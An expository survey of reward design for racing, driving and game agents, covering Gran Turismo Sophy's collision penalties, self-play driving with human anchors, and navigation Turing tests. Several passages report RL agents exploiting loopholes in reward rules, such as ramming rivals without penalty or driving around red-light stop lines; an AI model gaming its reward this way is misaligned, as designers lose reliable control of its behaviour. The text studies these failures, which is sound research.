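Even people who know the game disagree about good conduct. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a study of rewards written by a language model, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked ten of them to compare pairs of agents and pick the one that better followed an instruction to win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. Their choices agreed 79 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The instruction mixed speed with conduct, so not all of the disagreement was about sportsmanship.

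### From a timid agent to an aggressive one

The team at first penalised every collision. Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the first tests against strong players at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game. The agent was sometimes too cautious, and braked when another car passed it or when it was following one. The penalty applied even when the other driver caused the collision, so the agent learned to keep away from anyone who might hit it. A rival who noticed this could have gained places by driving close to it.

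To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with very large collision penalties. The agent did nothing a steward would have penalised, but it also stopped racing. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove around the track alone.

An earlier Gran Turismo agent had shown the same pattern with walls. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent with no wall penalty scraped along the walls in sharp bends instead of braking. It either ignored a fixed penalty or stood still, depending on the penalty's size. Making the penalty proportional to the car's kinetic energy solved this. Collisions with other drivers are harder to penalize this way, because even a gentle touch can be a foul, and the other driver may be to blame for a hard crash.

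The Sophy team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame, which would have made the style reward partly learned, but they had too few collisions that stewards had judged. Instead they wrote rules based on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. They tried several versions, and each time the agent found ways to hit other cars without a penalty.

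Just over a week before a public event in July 2021, Polyphony Digital's drivers raced against the latest agents. The agents rammed cars out of the way and aggressively blocked drivers who tried to pass. The drivers told the team that the event's officials would disqualify such agents for poor sportsmanship.

### The final collision penalties

In the remaining week, the team changed the reward, trained new agents and tested them. The new reward had a small penalty for any collision and added larger penalties for the worst kinds.

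The any-collision penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent touches another car, whoever is at fault. Penalizing all contact is meant to close the loopholes.

The rear-end penalty applies when the agent hits a car in front of it, and it rises with the square of the difference in velocity. The penalty at a closing speed of 10 metres per second is 25 times the penalty at 2. Wurman and colleagues singled out this kind of collision because it often makes the other driver lose control and often leads to a penalty from the stewards.

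The unsporting-collision penalty applies only at Sarthe, where high speeds make collisions hard to avoid. When the team tried raising the penalty for any collision there, the agent became very timid. The unsporting-collision penalty applies when the agent hits a car from behind or from the side on a straight. It also applies to any collision in a bend, unless the other car ran into the agent from behind.

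The penalties add up, so an agent that runs into the back of another car on a straight at Sarthe gets all three, while one that is hit from behind in a bend gets only the small basic penalty. The team therefore kept a rule for assigning blame, but in the final reward an agent that escapes blame still gets the basic penalty, where the earlier rewards gave it none. As a result, an agent gains much less from a gap in the rule.

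### Why a more exact rule produced worse driving

Wurman and colleagues report that when they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive. A rule that assigns blame well in ordinary collisions can still fail in training, because the agent searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward, and pushing a rival aside without a penalty earns a lot.

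A collision rule can wrongly penalise an innocent driver or excuse a guilty one. Penalising every collision produces only the first mistake, which makes an agent timid. Each exception that a designer adds for innocent drivers may also excuse some guilty ones, and the agent can learn to exploit those cases. For example, a rule that always blames the car behind would excuse an agent that brakes sharply in front of a rival. Even a rule that agreed with the stewards on 95 percent of past collisions could fail, because the agent could spend thousands of hours learning to cause the kinds of collision the rule misjudges, which the drivers in the past collisions had not done.

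In a test close to this comparison, reported in the 2022 paper, researchers trained some agents without the any-collision penalty and others without any collision penalties. Each type raced in teams of four against four copies of the final Sophy at Sarthe, in sets of ten races. The researchers counted "questionable collisions", a rough indication of how often stewards might have intervened. Agents became notably more aggressive as penalties were removed, and stewards and test drivers judged both altered versions much too unsportsmanlike. The agents without the any-collision penalty still had the more selective ones, so penalising only the worst contact was not enough.

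### Why the same penalty later worked

The any-collision penalty had made the early agent timid, but the final agent raced confidently with it. Sony AI's explanation is that the agent had become a better driver and had trained against better opponents. This makes sense because the penalty's effect depends on how likely a collision is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing a car earns 10 points and hitting it loses 60. A clumsy driver who hits the other car in 30 percent of passes loses 8 points per pass on average and should stay back, while a skilled driver who hits it in 5 percent gains 7 and should pass.

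Part of the improvement came from how the agent perceived other cars. One early version used simulated rays that measured the distance to the nearest car in each direction. The rays could miss a car entirely, and they did not directly show how fast it was moving. An agent has good reason to keep its distance if it cannot tell whether the car in front is braking. Another version divided the surroundings into a grid, but each cell could represent only one car, and the readings jumped when a car crossed between cells. The final version used ordered lists of the cars ahead and behind, with the position and movement of each.

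The choice of training opponents also mattered. Agents that race only against copies of themselves learn to race as if everyone brakes as late as they do. If a human brakes a fraction of a second earlier, the agent runs into the back of the car and gets the penalty. The team therefore trained the agent against a mix of the game's own computer drivers and well-behaved agents from earlier experiments.

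To measure the effect of this choice, the researchers trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents, then raced the agents against the final Sophy.

| Training opponents | Result against the final Sophy |
|---|---|
| The game's own computer drivers | Middling scores, many questionable collisions |
| Agents prone to causing accidents | Low competitiveness, because the agents avoided other cars |
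| The team's mixture | Best scores and best conduct |

Agents trained among reckless drivers learned that being near another car usually leads to a collision, which Sony AI compares to "learned helplessness". So the same reward can produce a timid, reckless or well-behaved driver, depending on the drivers the agent trains against. Comparing agents trained against different drivers is better evidence for this than comparing the early and final agents, because the final any-collision penalty was small and may have had less weight than the early one.

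### The 2021 races

Four copies of Sophy raced four of the world's best Gran Turismo players on 2 July 2021, and again on 21 October. The first car to finish earned 10 points and the last earned 1, with double points at Sarthe. The table lists Sophy's points first.

| Event | Seaside and Maggiore tracks | Sarthe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 40–38 | 30–48 | 70–86 |
| October | 54–24 | 50–28 | 104–52 |

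The July agents drove acceptably but lost. Stewards recorded two collision infractions and one warning for Sophy, compared with one collision infraction for the human players. These incidents are too few to show that Sophy drove less fairly.

Part of Sophy's weakness in July was that it gave way too easily. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes the last lap at Sarthe, where one of its cars passed Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place and then braked when Yamanaka came back past. Its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once they fell behind, so it had little experience of cars trying to overtake it. The team trained stronger opponents and added a test that recreated the pass, so they could reject agents that gave way. In October, a Sophy car and Yamanaka came nearly wheel to wheel at almost the same place, but Sophy did not give way and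 won the race.

That car had started in front, collided with a human driver in the first bends and fallen to last place. Sarthe again had the most incidents. Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact there, and the human players received one penalty and two warnings. Sophy won clearly, with a disciplinary record roughly like its opponents'.

### How human judgement shaped the result

Sophy is strong evidence that a hand-written reward can produce socially acceptable behaviour. It raced champions at close quarters, and its conduct was good enough for competition, even though it had no recordings of polite driving to imitate and no learned model of the stewards' opinions. The task made this easier because most of the driving that people object to leads to contact, which the game detects. The designer of a walking robot has no comparable signal to show when an arm looks odd.

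But people judged Sophy's behaviour throughout its development. Stewards helped shape the blame rules, and test drivers rejected agents that exploited them. The engineers then turned the drivers' complaints into new reward terms and weights. Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment used human judgements to train a reward model automatically, while the Sophy team did the equivalent by hand. The advantage of doing it by hand is that anyone can read the final formula, and a tester can explain what was wrong instead of only picking the better of two clips.

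People also chose which agents would race. Even late in training, an agent's skills kept fluctuating, so the team saved thousands of versions. A program filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off course, and a committee then reviewed scores, plots and videos to find the most competitive and best behaved. The finalists raced against test drivers, whose opinions helped decide the choice. The crowded start at Sarthe was so difficult that, for the first 2,100 metres, the team used a separate policy that the test drivers had found acceptable, and then switched to a more competitive one.

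When the team compared training opponents, it used the last version of the agent from each training run instead of picking the best one, and the agents trained against the standard mixture still drove better than the others. The reward and the opponents therefore explain much of how well the agents drove, even if careful selection also helped those at the public events.

Sony AI's retrospective *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes the reward as the product of years of iterative design. The project began with about a dozen engineers and researchers, had doubled in size by January 2021, and eventually had access to more than 1,000 PlayStation 4 consoles. The repair before the July event took only a week, but the team already had the equipment to train and test many agents at once, and expert drivers who could identify the fault. Alisa Devlic, one of the researchers, says in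 the retrospective that they had neither precise rules of etiquette nor a dataset to learn them from.

Tuning a reward with eight weights is hard even for a much simpler task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights for a simulated lunar lander so that it would land on a target, as an expert preferred. Five practitioners could check, for each pair of landings, whether their reward gave a higher total to the one the expert preferred. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, but agents trained on their final rewards hit the target in only 20 percent of trials. The other six also saw a single score for overall agreement with the expert, and their agents hit the target in 63 percent. The groups were small, but the result suggests that designers need help to turn an expert's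 judgement into weights. Muslimani and colleagues also trained reward models directly on human preferences in *Gran Turismo 7*, which produced recognisably different driving styles.

### Later releases

Players first raced against Sophy in February 2023, in a limited mode of *Gran Turismo 7* with four circuits. Version 2.0 became a permanent part of the game that November, with more than 340 cars and nine tracks. Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 and let players set up their own races against it. Version 3.0 was released in December 2025 in a paid expansion called the Power Pack.

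The reward changed too. The 2026 retrospective lists smooth steering among the reward's aims, although none of the eight terms in the 2022 paper measures it. The original agent steered much less smoothly than a human expert, partly because it acted only ten times a second. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) trains an agent to race from camera images, with separate penalties for abrupt and inconsistent steering. It also keeps a fixed penalty for any contact with another car and another that rises with the square of the speed difference.

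Human experts still typically judge the sportsmanship of agents meant for the released game, according to Ma and colleagues. Sony AI says it trained version 2.1 of Sophy to show more sportsmanship, finesse and temperament. Players may also want other qualities in an opponent. O'Carroll's *Game review*, which covers the Power Pack, calls Sophy "challenging, aggressive and vindictive. Just like a human!" and lists this among the game's good points.

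## Self-play driving with and without human data

Most of the behavior that racing drivers object to ends in contact, which a game can detect. On public roads, people also object to cars that cut in, follow too closely or don't wait their turn, even when there is no collision. A designer can write a reward term for each of these faults, but a term that sounds sensible can make the driving worse.

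Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to teach cars to drive. They judged that 13 clearly used reward shaping and another two arguably did. The added terms encouraged behaviour such as staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, keeping a distance or steering straight. One reward penalised changing lanes. Staying in lane is usually part of good driving, since weaving is unpleasant and somewhat dangerous, but the penalty also discourages a car from moving over to give more room to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

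The weights were often wrong too. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both totals, seven scored the crashing car higher. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 100 for a collision. On a one-kilometre trip, the car that crashes halfway gets 400 points and the parked car gets none. The other two rewards scored the parked car higher but were still lenient about crashes. By the paper's rough estimate, the strictest of the nine would favour driving over staying parked even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

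Such rewards can survive because designers tune them by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done so. Tuning removes the faults that appear in the test scenes but may leave others. Knox and colleagues repeat the usual advice to reward outcomes instead of methods. Following this advice would remove the lane-change penalty, but an outcome such as arriving without a collision doesn't distinguish a considerate driver from a pushy one.

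### Nine terms and many kinds of driver

The best case for hand-written reward terms in driving is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Apple. The team built a simulator called GIGAFLOW and trained a driving policy in it through self-play, without any human driving data. Copies of the agent controlled all the other moving road users. The reward is the sum of nine terms.

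| Term | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for reaching each waypoint and the destination |
| Collision | Penalty for hitting another road user, larger at high speed |
| Off-road | Penalty for leaving the road |
| Comfort | Penalty for hard acceleration, braking or turning, and for abrupt changes in them |
| Lane | Small reward for staying centred and parallel to the lane, penalty for driving against traffic |
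| Velocity | Small reward for moving along the lane faster than 2.5 metres per second |
| Reverse | Small penalty for driving backwards |
| Stop line | Penalty for crossing the line at a red light |
| Time | Tiny penalty for each moment the car is moving |

Several of these are the kind of shaping that Knox and colleagues warn about. GIGAFLOW reduces the danger by drawing most of the weights at random for each agent at the start of each trial. The basic collision penalty, for example, ranges from 0 to 3. Each agent observes its own weights but not those of other agents. A single network therefore learns to drive cautiously under some weights and to run red lights under others, and a few agents drive against the traffic. GIGAFLOW also varies the size of the agents, from a pedestrian's footprint to a vehicle seven metres long.

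Up to 5 percent of agents occasionally cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake sharply at random moments. The other agents cannot tell which ones these are, so they have to leave room for mistakes. The Gran Turismo team had mixed its training opponents for a similar reason. After training, a user can choose a driving style by setting the reward weights, without retraining.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Some skills appeared late. For example, in a test where an accident blocked all but one lane of a highway, the agents merged reliably only after about 90 million kilometres of training.

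The finished policy beat specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, two of which start from recorded real traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also found that an agent averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents in a long simulated test with cautious weights for every car. Every driver in that test was a copy of the same policy, so the result shows that the copies can drive safely around one another, but it is much weaker evidence of how safely they would drive around people.

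### Measuring how human the driving is

The team compared the policy with human drivers using the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a test from the driverless-car company Waymo. A program receives the first 1.1 seconds of a recorded traffic scene and simulates the next eight seconds several times. The test uses the spread of these simulations to estimate how probable the real drivers' behaviour was on nine features, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. It then combines the results into a realism score.

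| Driver | Realism score | Speed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human driving | 0.722 | 0.561 | 1.000 |
| Best published model in the comparison | 0.659 | 0.429 | 0.959 |
| GIGAFLOW | 0.619 | 0.261 | 0.947 |
| Everyone stays still | 0.501 | 0.041 | 0.947 |

GIGAFLOW's score is impressive for a policy that never saw a human drive, and it beat several models that had learned from recordings. But the bottom row shows how much of the score a program can get without driving at all, because parked cars, like real drivers, rarely crash. GIGAFLOW did worse on speed than all ten published models in the comparison, though it did better on acceleration than nine of them. It drove smoothly and avoided collisions but did not choose speeds as people do.

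Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the driving naturalistic and point to skills such as zipper merges and three-point turns. They did not ask passengers or other drivers what they thought of it.

### Traffic rules that the reward leaves out

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for the streets of Tartu, Estonia. Their reward closely followed GIGAFLOW's, with random weights and a penalty for crossing a red light's stop line. The line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so some agents learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around it. The team inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16 percent to this trick. Most of the others occurred because training and the benchmark used different rules for when a car has run a light.

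The agents also often did not follow the usual rules of priority. In 63 test encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line, there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way 59 percent of the time. Hiding the lines from the agents changed the outcome of only one encounter. At crosswalks, the policy stopped for a waiting pedestrian 39 percent of the time. When the pedestrian was already walking, it usually passed behind them, but in 15 percent of cases it cut across in front.

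GIGAFLOW may not share these faults. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and the better one trained on 57 years of driving instead of 9,500. GIGAFLOW ran very few red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe its red-light rule was much like theirs. More training or an extra penalty for being inside the junction on red might close the loophole.

Giving way is harder to fix. The reward had no term for it, and the team could not find a general rule for deciding whether a car had given way at a line, because a car might slow slightly to let another pass or slow just as much for a bend. Sisask and colleagues suggest learning such behaviour from human data.

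### Penalising departures from human driving

When every driver is a copy of the same agent, any convention works as long as all the copies follow it. Cornelisse and Vinitsky point out in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) that such agents have no reason to prefer one side of the road to the other. They may also drive closer together than people would tolerate, because each can count on the others to react as it would. Cornelisse and Vinitsky therefore added a human anchor, a policy that imitates recorded drivers, and penalised the agent for departing from it. Researchers had already used human anchors for the board game Diplomacy.

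The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In a given situation, let τ(a) be the probability that the anchor takes action a, and π(a) the probability that the agent takes it. The divergence is

KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a)·log(τ(a)/π(a))

where the sum runs over all possible actions. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose a car is approaching a junction as another arrives, with only three actions available.

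| | Anchor | Patient agent | Pushy agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Coast | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Accelerate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence from the anchor | | 0.03 | 2.08 |

The patient agent is slightly less cautious than the anchor and receives almost no penalty for it. The pushy agent's penalty is about 70 times as large, nearly all of it because the agent seldom brakes where people usually do.

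The order of τ and π in the divergence matters. If half of human drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, an agent that always passes on the right has an infinite divergence, because it gives no probability to passing on the left. With the order reversed, the divergence would be only 0.69. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's order therefore pushes the agent to keep some probability on every common human choice, while an adversarial motion prior often lets an agent settle on a few of the recorded movements.

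Training minimises

loss = (1 − λ)·(reinforcement learning loss) + λ·(average KL divergence)

where λ sets the strength of the anchor. The reinforcement learning loss is that of proximal policy optimisation, so the authors call the method Human-Regularized PPO, or HR-PPO. The average covers the situations the agent gets into during self-play, including ones that no recording contains. Behavioural cloning alone compares the policy with human actions only in the recorded situations.

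The anchor has to learn from human steering and acceleration, which a program can infer from a car's successive positions. Cornelisse and Vinitsky inferred these actions for 200 scenes from Waymo's recordings, about 30 minutes of driving. The only reward was +1 for reaching the destination. A car that crashed or left the road disappeared from the scene and could no longer earn it.

The agent then controlled one vehicle in each of 10,000 new scenes while the others repeated their recorded movements. The anchor reduced the share of trials with a collision from 27.3 to 14.65 percent. In the training scenes, it also kept the agent much closer to the human drivers' paths, with an average distance of 0.54 compared with 1.32 without it. But a collision in about one of every seven trials is still a very poor record. The simulator was slow, and training covered only 140 million steps.

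### Thirty minutes of human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much faster simulator. Vinitsky worked on this study, GIGAFLOW and HR-PPO. The team calls the method spiced self-play because a little human data changes the result, as spice changes a dish. Training has two stages.

1. A network learns by behavioural cloning to predict what human drivers did. The team used only the recordings of Waymo's own car, with an expert at the wheel, because the data on surrounding vehicles were noisier and some of those drivers may have driven badly. The program then freezes this anchor.
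2. A second network starts from random behaviour and learns by self-play. It gets +1 for coming within two metres of its destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The loss is the usual reinforcement learning loss plus 0.075 times the average KL divergence from the anchor.

This reward is sparse and has no terms for lanes, comfort, speed or distance from other cars. The second stage covers 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

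The table shows how the policies did in 10,000 new scenes among replayed human drivers. A collision counts as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. The last row shows SMART, an imitation model that learned from Waymo's full training set.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions (%) | All collisions (%) | Road departures (%) | Clean arrivals (%) |
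|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

With 30 minutes to 3 hours of data, the anchor reduced at-fault collisions by about two-thirds. More data made little difference. On its own, the 30-minute anchor arrived cleanly only 37 percent of the time, so self-play must have corrected many of its mistakes. Similarly, in the earlier study, replaying the recorded human actions took the car off the road in more than 12 percent of cases, but the anchored agents left the road in only 2 to 4 percent.

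Severe collisions also became rarer with the anchor. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 percent to 2 percent, and the largest change in speed fell by half, from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The 23.3 percent needs some caution because it may conflict with other published figures for the unanchored policy. 61.6 percent of that policy's at-fault collisions were above 5 miles per hour and 94.2 percent were above 1. Together, the three shares imply an average change of at least 2.6 metres per second, but the published average is 2.1, so at least one of these four figures must be wrong.

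Cornelisse and colleagues watched videos of both policies and judged the anchored one more considerate, though nobody outside the team rated the driving. The anchored policy kept a greater distance, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions, even though the reward had no term for any of these behaviors.

### Why discounting makes an agent hurry

The most obvious difference between the two policies was speed. On average, the unanchored policy finished its trip in 38 steps, or 3.8 seconds, and the anchored one took 64. The reward has no term for time, but the discount factor makes early arrival more valuable. With a factor of 0.99 per step, the +1 for arriving after n steps is worth 0.99ⁿ at the start of the trip.

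| Time of arrival | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| 38 steps | 0.68 |
| 64 steps | 0.53 |

Hurrying therefore makes the same trip worth 30 percent more. If the agent could save those 26 steps only by taking risks, it would still gain reward on average as long as the chance of a collision stayed below about 11 percent, assuming the collision came when the car would otherwise have arrived. Most people want to arrive on time, but they don't try to save every second, and they would not accept that risk to save 2.6 seconds.

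The unanchored policy was on average 13.3 metres from the recorded human driver's position along the direction of travel, but only 2.4 metres away sideways. It followed roughly the same route but drove much too fast. The anchor reduced these distances to 5.6 and 1.3 metres.

Raising the discount factor may also reduce a self-play policy's haste, without human data. GIGAFLOW uses a discount factor of 0.999 and a step of 0.3 seconds, so a ten-second wait reduces the value of a later reward by about 3 percent. With the settings that Cornelisse and colleagues used, the same wait would reduce it by 63 percent. Some of their unanchored policy's haste may therefore come from the discount factor, which was the same for both of their policies. A designer could try a factor closer to 1 before collecting any human data, although this usually makes learning harder.

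Even in GIGAFLOW, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues had to adjust the training so that agents would wait at red lights. They kept every red light to ten seconds or less, because an agent facing a long wait might get more reward by running the light and taking the penalty. They also switched off the time penalty for stationary cars. The trained agents still waited at the longer red lights in the benchmarks.

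### Human-like driving and safe driving

The anchor also raised the Waymo realism score, from 0.680 for self-play alone to 0.725 for the policy with 30 minutes of human data. SMART scored highest, at 0.755. These scores are probably not comparable with GIGAFLOW's 0.62, because recorded human driving gets only 0.722 under the scoring rules GIGAFLOW used.

SMART was the most human-like of the three by this measure, but its rate of at-fault collisions was more than twice that of the anchored policy. SMART learns to imitate recorded movements, and most recorded moments are uneventful, so a model can reproduce ordinary speeds and distances very well and still make a small mistake that leads to a crash. It also never trains with other drivers who respond to it. When SMART controlled every vehicle in a scene, its collision rate rose to 6.1 percent. The anchored policies collided in 0.2 percent of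 such trials, whether they had 30 minutes or 3 hours of data.

Avoiding crashes also doesn't make a car drive like a person, as the parked cars in the GIGAFLOW comparison show, so a designer who wants safe and human-like driving has to test for both. Realism scores and collision counts still don't measure social acceptability, since a realism score can reward common bad habits and a collision count would miss a driver who forces everyone else to brake.

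### What the replay tests can hide

The anchored policies left the road about twice as often as the unanchored one. With 30 minutes of data, this cancelled out the reduction in collisions, so the share of clean arrivals hardly changed. The recordings may partly explain the off-road driving. When the team converted human drives into the simulator's limited set of actions and replayed them, 1.2 percent left the road, close to the rate for the anchored policies.

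Replayed drivers also never react to the policy, so if it waits at a junction where the human driver went ahead, the car behind may run into it. The at-fault measure excludes such collisions, which is fair but makes a cautious policy look better than it is. Subtracting the at-fault collisions from the total leaves 0.6 percent for self-play alone, 1.3 percent with 30 minutes of data and 1.0 percent with 3 hours. Real drivers would probably have braked in many of these cases, but some might not have expected the car to wait.

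Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the policies in 200 difficult scenes with many crossing paths. Besides the replayed drivers, they used simple programmed drivers that slow down for a car ahead.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions with replayed drivers (%) | At-fault collisions with reacting drivers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.6 | 2.8 |
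| | 3 hours | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 2.7 | Not tested |

The anchor helped less when the other drivers reacted, and with 3 hours of data the difference was well within the margins of error. SMART's disadvantage in at-fault collisions also disappeared in these scenes, although it still completed far fewer trips. The programmed drivers follow fixed paths and are a crude substitute for people, so these results are not strong evidence against the anchor, but they suggest that the two-thirds reduction in the main test is partly due to replay. The team has not tested the policy on a road.

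The "30 minutes" counts only the driving that the anchor imitates. Self-play also used up to 50,000 recorded scenes, each with a real road layout and the starting positions and destinations of real road users. With the 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate fell from 14 percent with ten training scenes to 0.7 percent with 50,000. The unanchored policy had the same scenes, so the comparison between the two is fair, but someone without such a collection could not expect the same result from half an hour of driving.

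### Anchors or more reward terms

Cornelisse and colleagues present the anchor as an alternative to GIGAFLOW's nine reward terms, which they regard as laborious to design. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the same reward minimalistic. The experiments don't show which approach works better, because the policy without an anchor was rewarded only for arriving safely, with no comfort or lane terms. It also trained without reckless drivers, and its discount factor encouraged haste.

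In a rough comparison on scenes from the same Waymo dataset, GIGAFLOW's policy was on average 5.9 metres from where the human driver had been at the same moment. The anchored policy also averaged 5.9 metres, and the unanchored one 14.1. The tests used different simulators and surrounding traffic, and GIGAFLOW had far more training, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the comparison doesn't suggest that written reward terms and varied opponents must leave a car further from human driving than an anchor does.

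Researchers continue to work on both approaches. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving as the anchor, on the grounds that agents trained by self-play alone may behave unpredictably around people. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that HR-PPO's anchor ties the agent to recorded behaviour and limits what the agent can learn through self-play. *SHRED* (2026) uses no anchor and gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate written rewards.

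The objection that human data limits a policy is strongest in emergencies, where recordings are scarce and a typical human reaction may not be the best one. Staying close to human behaviour helps when deciding who goes first at a junction, because other drivers already follow the human convention. With a single λ, the pull toward human behaviour is equally strong in both situations. The obvious experiment is to train one policy with GIGAFLOW's reward terms, one with a human anchor and one with both, at the same scale and discount factor, and then have people drive among them.

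## Game-playing agents with human judges and partners

In most of the driving studies, the researchers judged human-likeness from statistics or from videos they watched themselves. Games make it easier to have other people judge, either by watching an agent play or by playing alongside it. The results of these two tests can differ, because an agent may pass for a person and still be a poor partner.

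### The Navigation Turing Test

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, tested whether people could tell a trained agent from a human player when both just walked to a marked spot. The study used a combat game from the studio Ninja Theory with the fighting removed. Each trial began on an island beside a map of about 500 by 320 metres, and the player had to jump across to the map and reach a target in one of 16 places.

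Two agents learned the task by reinforcement learning. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, including its position and the direction and distance of the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image of the scene. Both earned a dense reward for getting closer to the target, +1 for arriving, −1 for falling off the map and −0.01 for every step. The reward had no term for how a character should walk. Both agents learned to reach the target reliably.

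Sixty judges, recruited through company mailing lists, watched pairs of videos side by side and chose the video more likely to show a human player. Half of them compared people with the hybrid agent and half compared people with the symbolic one. Each judge saw six such pairs and four pairs with one video of each agent. The team cut the last seconds of the human videos because the players had stood still while they stopped the recording.

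The judges picked out the person in 84 percent of comparisons with the hybrid agent and 77 percent with the symbolic one, so by this measure the hybrid was slightly easier to spot. But when judges compared the two agents directly, they more often thought the hybrid looked human (78 percent in one group and 62 percent in the other). An agent's apparent human-likeness therefore depends partly on what judges compare it with.

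Human judges are too slow to consult after every change to an agent, so Devlin and colleagues trained six classifiers to replace them. The classifiers learned to distinguish human recordings from agent recordings without using any judges' opinions. On new recordings, their accuracy ranged from 58 to 85 percent. The majority of judges had correctly identified the human in every pair of person and agent, so these figures also measure agreement with the majority.

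The two best classifiers received only the character's position on the map. One of them processed each position separately, so it had no direct information about speed or smoothness. It probably learned where people tend to walk, which is not what a judge watching a video would notice. All six classifiers were poor at predicting which of two agents the judges would find more human, which is the comparison a designer needs when trying to improve an agent. Devlin and colleagues advise against using such a classifier as a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier. Adversarial motion priors reduce this problem by retraining the discriminator as the agent changes.

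### Three penalties and finer steering

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) set out to build an agent that would pass the test. They watched the two older agents, listed three faults and added a penalty for each to the hybrid agent's reward.

| Fault | Added penalty |
|---|---|
| Swinging the camera or turning suddenly | A penalty when the camera angle changes by more than a threshold of 0.15 |
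| Running into walls | −0.05 for a collision |
| Moving too slowly | −0.01 for a step that covers less than 220 map units |

Hitting a wall therefore carries the same penalty as five extra steps, on a journey that takes a skilled agent about 60 steps, or 12 seconds.

Milani and colleagues also let the agent turn by six angles on each side, where the older agents had three. An agent that can turn only by 30, 45 or 90 degrees can hardly follow a smooth curve, whatever its reward. Because they introduced the extra angles and the penalties together, their study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalties.

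The judges were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each judge watched six pairs of videos, with one video of a person and one of an agent in each pair, and chose which of the two moved more like a human would in the real world. A judge's accuracy was the share of pairs in which they chose the person. An agent passed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the median accuracy included 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

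| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | No |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.00 | No |
| Hybrid with added penalties and finer steering | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | Yes |

The three agents took about the same time to reach the target, so the result doesn't reflect a difference in skill.

The criterion is fairly lenient. With six pairs per judge, the median would probably still be three correct answers even if judges picked out the person 55 percent of the time. A small sample also makes passing easier, because it widens the interval. To check whether the different numbers of judges mattered, Milani and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 of the 92 judges, and the agent passed every time. Even if the new agent was slightly recognisable, a fall from five correct answers in six to three is a large improvement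 from adding three short penalties and some extra turning angles.

### The cues that judges use

Milani and colleagues also sorted 395 of the judges' written explanations by the cues they mentioned. The most common were smooth movement, clear purpose, and attention to the surroundings, such as staying on a path or collecting useful items. Smoothness made up about 40 percent of the cues for behaviour judges thought human and about 49 percent for behaviour they thought artificial. Some judges mentioned collisions, compared the movement with their own play, or could only describe a feeling. The judges used much the same cues for the agent that passed as for the hybrid agent that failed.

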